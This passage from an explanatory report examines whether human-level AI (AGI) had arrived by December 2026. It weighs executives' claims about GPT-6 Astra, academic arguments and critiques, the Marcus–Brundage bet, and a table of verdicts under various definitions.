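$$0.50 \times 0.24 = 12\%.$$

Anyone who quotes the 2030 date as a forecast of AGI is leaving out the second number.

A vague criterion has the opposite problem. The Manifold market on "weak AGI" by the end of 2025 would pay out if "industry experts" agreed that it had arrived. One reader wanted to bet but refused these terms, objecting that people in the industry are biased. The market also has no rule for who counts as an expert or how many have to agree. A bettor therefore has to predict what certain people will say, and may lose despite being right about the technology.

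Most people who write these criteria combine exact conditions with human judges. Metaculus accepts a demonstration or a credible statement from the developers. If people dispute the result of the weaker question, its author and two AI experts chosen by the author vote on it. This settles the dispute but gives the author a good deal of influence over the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's majority vote spreads the influence more widely, though a panel that votes in 2050 may include few of the members who made the forecasts.

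Judges can apply a criterion better if it comes with a statement of its purpose. The Metaculus question, for example, requires a "unified" system, meaning one that is not "cobbled together" from parts that each specialise in one of the tests. Judges could therefore reject a chatbot, an Atari player and an exam program presented behind a single screen, even if the combination achieved all four scores.

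## Has human-level AI been reached, and by which definition?

Two of the AI industry's best-known executives said in 2026 that AGI had arrived. Their critics disagreed partly about what current systems can do, but mostly about what would count as AGI. This makes the dispute a useful test of the definitions, since people can now check whether real systems meet each one.

### Three announcements

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the first claim in March on Lex Fridman's podcast. According to NDTV's *'I Think We've Achieved AGI'*, Fridman asked how far away we were from an AI that could start, grow and run a company worth more than a billion dollars. "I think it's now," Huang replied. "I think we've achieved AGI." He then imagined a social app or digital influencer that becomes an instant success but fades away after a couple of months. He added that the odds of 100,000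 AI agents building Nvidia were zero per cent.

Fridman's definition is fairly specific, and Huang's example doesn't meet it because the imaginary business starts and grows but nobody keeps it running. Huang also said only that such a success wouldn't surprise him, not that one had happened.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the second claim on 3 September, when he briefed reporters on GPT-6 Astra. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. He based this mainly on Astra's ability to use a computer as a person would, filling out forms and working through spreadsheets. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Brockman had once expected AGI to come in one moment, but now thought it had come in bits and pieces. He left users to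 decide whether Astra qualified as AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Brockman has come closest to giving a criterion in a prediction from the spring, quoted in StationLM's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He expected AGI to be uneven in ability but still able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. Such tests favour difficult tasks, but a system that met Brockman's description should not fail so many of them.

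Huang made the third claim on 6 September, when he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built the Texas data centre where OpenAI trained Astra. Huang noted that Astra had trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. The only evidence Huang gave was the model itself, and his financial interest is a good reason to ask for more, though it doesn't make the claim false.

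Shortly before the launch, however, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also said it was "sort of" here, or close. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, agreed with Altman about the term. But he told the Australian magazine Information Age that it was less meaningless to OpenAI because the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

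### What the AGI Society checked

On 10 September the AGI Society, which publishes a journal and holds conferences on the subject, compared the September claims with the public evidence and found that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web, however, attributes a definition to Brockman, "generally smarter than humans", which OpenAI has used before. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that this phrase doesn't specify which humans, at what tasks, under what conditions or with what tools.

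The Society therefore used other people's definitions. It compared Astra's results with tests proposed since 1950, including Turing's game, the coffee test, Nilsson's employment test and DeepMind's levels. It also considered benchmarks for robots, self-driving cars and automated science. One of the less familiar tests is the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something its designers can't explain from how they built it.

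Much of the evidence needed to judge Astra was missing or came from other systems. For both Turing's game and the Lovelace Test, the Society relied on results from earlier GPT models. Nobody had tested Astra directly on several other proposed aspects of general intelligence. These missing results don't count as failures, but they can't support a claim of success.

The Society also warned against giving one system credit for what another did. Within days of the claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof. Astra put the proof into a form that a computer can check and verified it, which is also impressive but is a different ability from finding the proof.

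Definitions like Nilsson's require a single general system. Three separate models that prove theorems, drive cars and fold towels would not meet such a definition, because none of them can do all three.

Astra's rank among the general models of its week depended on the measure. Willison (2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 61 on its Intelligence Index, level with OpenAI's previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar games, Astra was far ahead of both companies' earlier models. Calling Astra the first AGI because of the games means using a definition based on learning. Anyone who prefers the index would have to explain why Fable 5.1, which scored higher, was not the first AGI.

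### The case that machines got there earlier

The best arguments that AI has reached human level don't depend on Astra. In a 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig pointed to the many things language models could do without direct training. Agüera y Arcas has since told Musser that he thinks language made the difference, because a model that predicts the next word of any text has to learn a good deal about the world the text describes. A narrow training task can therefore produce a general ability.

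He accepts that language and reasoning can be separate in people. Someone with brain damage may lose the ability to speak or understand words but still do mathematics and play chess. He argues that these abilities aren't cleanly separated in a language model, and that the model can call on other programs where it is weak. This plausibly explains how generality arose, but it doesn't show that the models of 2023 did things as well as people.

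In a 2026 *Nature* essay, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks try to supply that part of the argument. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who co-wrote the Turing test study.) The four require both breadth (abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within those domains), Erika Johnson reports for their university, UC San Diego.

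They also argue that a system can be generally intelligent without being perfect, mastering every task, working as a human mind does or surpassing people. They point out that no individual person is perfect or masters every task, yet we don't doubt that people are generally intelligent. They don't require a body that can move either, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

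Chen and his colleagues propose three levels of evidence instead of one decisive test. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They don't think a machine needs to reach this level, because few people ever do. They conclude that leading language models already meet the first two.

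Chen and his colleagues' comparison with individuals is a strong objection to definitions that allow no weak spots. A machine with Henry Molaison's memory deficit, for example, could still be intelligent in their sense. But an employer who wants a machine to take over a job has good reason to use a stricter definition.

### Does benchmark success show general intelligence?

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the *Nature* essay mistakes good test results for real-world flexibility. Developers can train models on the tests or on data that closely resemble them. Models may then do well on the tests but worse when the setting changes slightly.

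They also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the photographs were new to them. Few would conclude that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. In a more recent comparison, humans and language models judged the reliability of news sources. They often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers.

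The news study is better evidence than the pigeons because it found a difference that matters in practice. A system that gives confident answers when it should express uncertainty causes problems for its users, whatever is going on inside it. Chen and his colleagues might answer that people also have false memories and biases, and we still consider them intelligent. This is fair, but it doesn't show whether the models' errors are as rare, or as easy to catch, as a competent person's.

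The critics' historical argument is only partly right. They say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence, and that people have recently weakened it to mean test scores or economic output. But Gubrud already defined it by industrial and military work in 1997. The critics also cite Legg and Hutter's definition as one of the original standards, but it counts only the rewards an agent earns. Two agents that always behaved identically would get the same score even if they worked differently inside, so this definition doesn't support the argument about hidden processes.

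Some of their other evidence is less convincing now. They say that language models have solved only isolated mathematical problems, some of which had stayed open because they were obscure. But OpenAI's internal model has since proposed a proof for Navier–Stokes, which is a well-known problem. They also cite the modest economic effects of AI, including an estimate that it will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. As Kapoor and Narayanan argued, though, a technology can be very capable long before companies reorganise to use it.

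In his first reaction to Astra, reproduced in gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus accepted reports that it was a genuine advance but called the robustness of its abilities "THE key question". He expected it to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. Walsh was confident that someone would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

Later results are mixed. Jack Clark describes an experiment in which models had to work with a simulator that left out some real physics. At their default settings, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 remained reliable. They measured where the simulator was accurate and adjusted their estimates, which is the sort of robustness Marcus was asking about. But Humanity's First Exam showed in November that the best models still made mistakes on variants of very easy questions, such as counting coffee mugs.

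Marcus also argued, in a discussion published by the World Science Festival, that most recent gains come from the harness, which he regards as old-fashioned symbolic AI, and not from making models larger. If he is right, people who expected scale alone to produce AGI were wrong. But a definition that applies to whole systems covers the model and the harness together, so his argument doesn't affect whether the combination is human-level.

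### Learning from less and creating something new

Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, objects to how current systems learn. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet or use vast computing power to answer simple queries. In his view, it would be more compact than a human mind and would learn and reason much better, despite being trained on far less text.

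No person would meet a standard for human-level AI that requires learning much better than people do. A fairer standard would require a system to learn about as efficiently as a person. Astra meets part of this standard, because it needed fewer actions than its human baseline on most levels of unfamiliar games. Its training does not meet the standard, because it used a large share of the text on the internet, far more than a person needs to read before learning to play a game.

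Chen and his colleagues answer that efficiency may result from general intelligence but doesn't define it. For Chollet and Bach, efficiency is close to the whole definition. The two sides could agree on every fact about Astra's training and still disagree about whether it is intelligent, so no experiment will settle this part of the dispute.

A related complaint is that models stop learning after training. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman replied that it matters whether a system learns from its users and adapts to their needs, but that whether it stores memories in its internal settings or in a scratchpad is a detail. He said notes had taken models surprisingly far. He has a point, since most definitions don't specify how a system should remember. But he offered no evidence that notes can support the kind of learning that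 takes a person months or years.

After using Astra, Ben Goertzel told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first point is an odd reason to deny that Astra is human-level. Goertzel has spent decades in AI research, and a machine that could do all of his work faster would easily match most people.

The second part is more serious, though it is hard to say how much creativity human-level AI requires. Most people never write a good novel or make a scientific discovery, but they do improvise jokes, excuses and meals. A correct Navier–Stokes proof would weaken the general claim that AI can only recombine what it has read, but it wouldn't refute Goertzel's remark about Astra, because the proof came from a different model.

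### The ten tasks of the Marcus and Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024, Marcus also made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Brundage wins and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Both agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

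The tasks exclude physical work, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly so that the result doesn't depend on advances in hardware. Developers may adapt a system to each task, but ten completely separate systems would not count. A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible with reasonable resources, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

The table lists the tasks in their original order. Under the bet's classification, ordinary adults should be able to do four of them, experts another two, and only the most proficient people the remaining four.

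| Task | Human standard | Best evidence by December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | Ordinary adult | Models describe short clips well | A trial with whole films they have not seen |
| 2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the text | Ordinary adult | Strong results on school reading tests | A trial with newly published novels |
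| 3. Write engaging obituaries with no invented facts | Ordinary adult | Fluent writing | A check of every statement against reliable sources |
| 4. Learn almost any new video game within hours | Ordinary adult | GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that carries its reasoning forward | Results on a wide range of commercial games |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Expert | GPT-6 Astra formatted a contract in a demonstration | Briefs that lawyers have judged and checked |
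| 6. Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Expert | Models write programs of this length; GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Evidence that they reliably leave no bugs |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Most proficient | No clear example | Books that independent judges put at this level |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Most proficient | No clear example | Screenplays that independent judges put at this level |
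| 9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Most proficient | An internal OpenAI model produced a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem | A ruling on whether mathematics counts and how much people helped |
| 10. Turn published proofs into a form a computer can check | Most proficient | GPT-6 Astra did this for the Navier–Stokes proof | Success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas |

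In September Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, a short news digest from 0dev, reports that Marcus credited Astra with one or two after Huang's post. The evidence is strongest for the fourth and tenth tasks, so two seems a reasonable count of what developers have shown, though it may be too low for what is feasible. Under the rules, the judges shouldn't mark a task as failed just because nobody has tried it, and several of these tasks seem to remain open more because nobody has run a proper trial than because no system is capable.

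The threshold of eight is hard to reach. A system that did everything expected of ordinary adults and experts would score six, so it would still need two of the four tasks at the limit of human ability. It could reach eight without writing a great book or screenplay only if it succeeded at everything else. A reader commented on the original post that very few people could do tasks seven to nine, and that a machine that did so would be closer to superintelligence.

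Success would therefore be strong evidence of human-level thinking, as Marcus and Brundage agreed, but failure would be weak evidence against it. Brundage could lose the bet even if a machine matched an expert in every one of these fields. Early forecasters in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning. Because the bet sets a high threshold, the remaining 17 per cent is not an estimate of the chance of AGI.

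### One set of systems, many verdicts

A definition can also set the threshold very low. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester describes a first stage, "competent AGI", that has to work effectively only within a specific domain and under close supervision. A product could easily meet that standard but fail the one in OpenAI's Charter.

Astra's launch changed the evidence a great deal for definitions based on efficient learning, but much less for the others. Language models had already passed a Turing test, and Chen and his colleagues had published their conclusion seven months earlier. Definitions that require physical work, dependable performance or lasting memory were not fully met before the launch, and still weren't in December.

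The table gives the verdict for each main definition as of December 2026. "Not shown" means the available evidence doesn't establish success, and "no verdict" means nobody can yet apply the definition properly.

| Definition | Verdict | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handles almost any request in language (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Reached by 2023 | Models did many things without direct training | A required level of performance |
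| Breadth and depth comparable to an individual person's (Chen and colleagues) | Reached | Conversation, olympiad results, PhD-level problems | Agreement on which weaknesses don't matter |
| Passes for human in conversation (Turing) | Reached in short games | Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with a persona 73% of the time | Longer games with expert interrogators |
| Does most paid jobs (Nilsson) | Not reached | Claude Fable 5.2 matched professionals on 41.3% of freelance projects; robots remain unreliable | One system that can learn unfamiliar jobs, including physical ones |
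| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's Charter) | Not shown | The same freelance result; no model met Epoch's standard for an employee | A rule for counting "most", and tests of work with clients and colleagues |
| Makes coffee in a stranger's house (Wozniak test) | Not reached | Robots have done parts of it in different places | One robot that does the whole job in many homes |
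| Matches a well-educated adult in ten domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not shown | GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100 in 2025 | A score for any 2026 model |
| At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks (Morris and colleagues) | No verdict | Strong results on many separate tests | An agreed list of tasks and matching human baselines |
| Above the median on all ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues' lower mark) | No verdict | Winning entries from the competition for new tests | A full set of tests and a representative human sample |
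| Achieves goals across all computable environments (Legg and Hutter) | No verdict | None that could settle it, because nobody can calculate the score | A practical substitute and a human threshold |
| Keeps adapting with too little knowledge and too few resources (Wang) | Not shown | Models learn within a session | A long trial of one system's own learning, and a human threshold |
| Learns any skill people can, as efficiently as they do (ARC Prize) | Not shown | GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on unfamiliar games | Open-ended tasks and skills that take months to learn |
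| Does eight of ten demanding tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Undecided until the end of 2027 | Good evidence on about two tasks | Trials of the others and the judges' decision |
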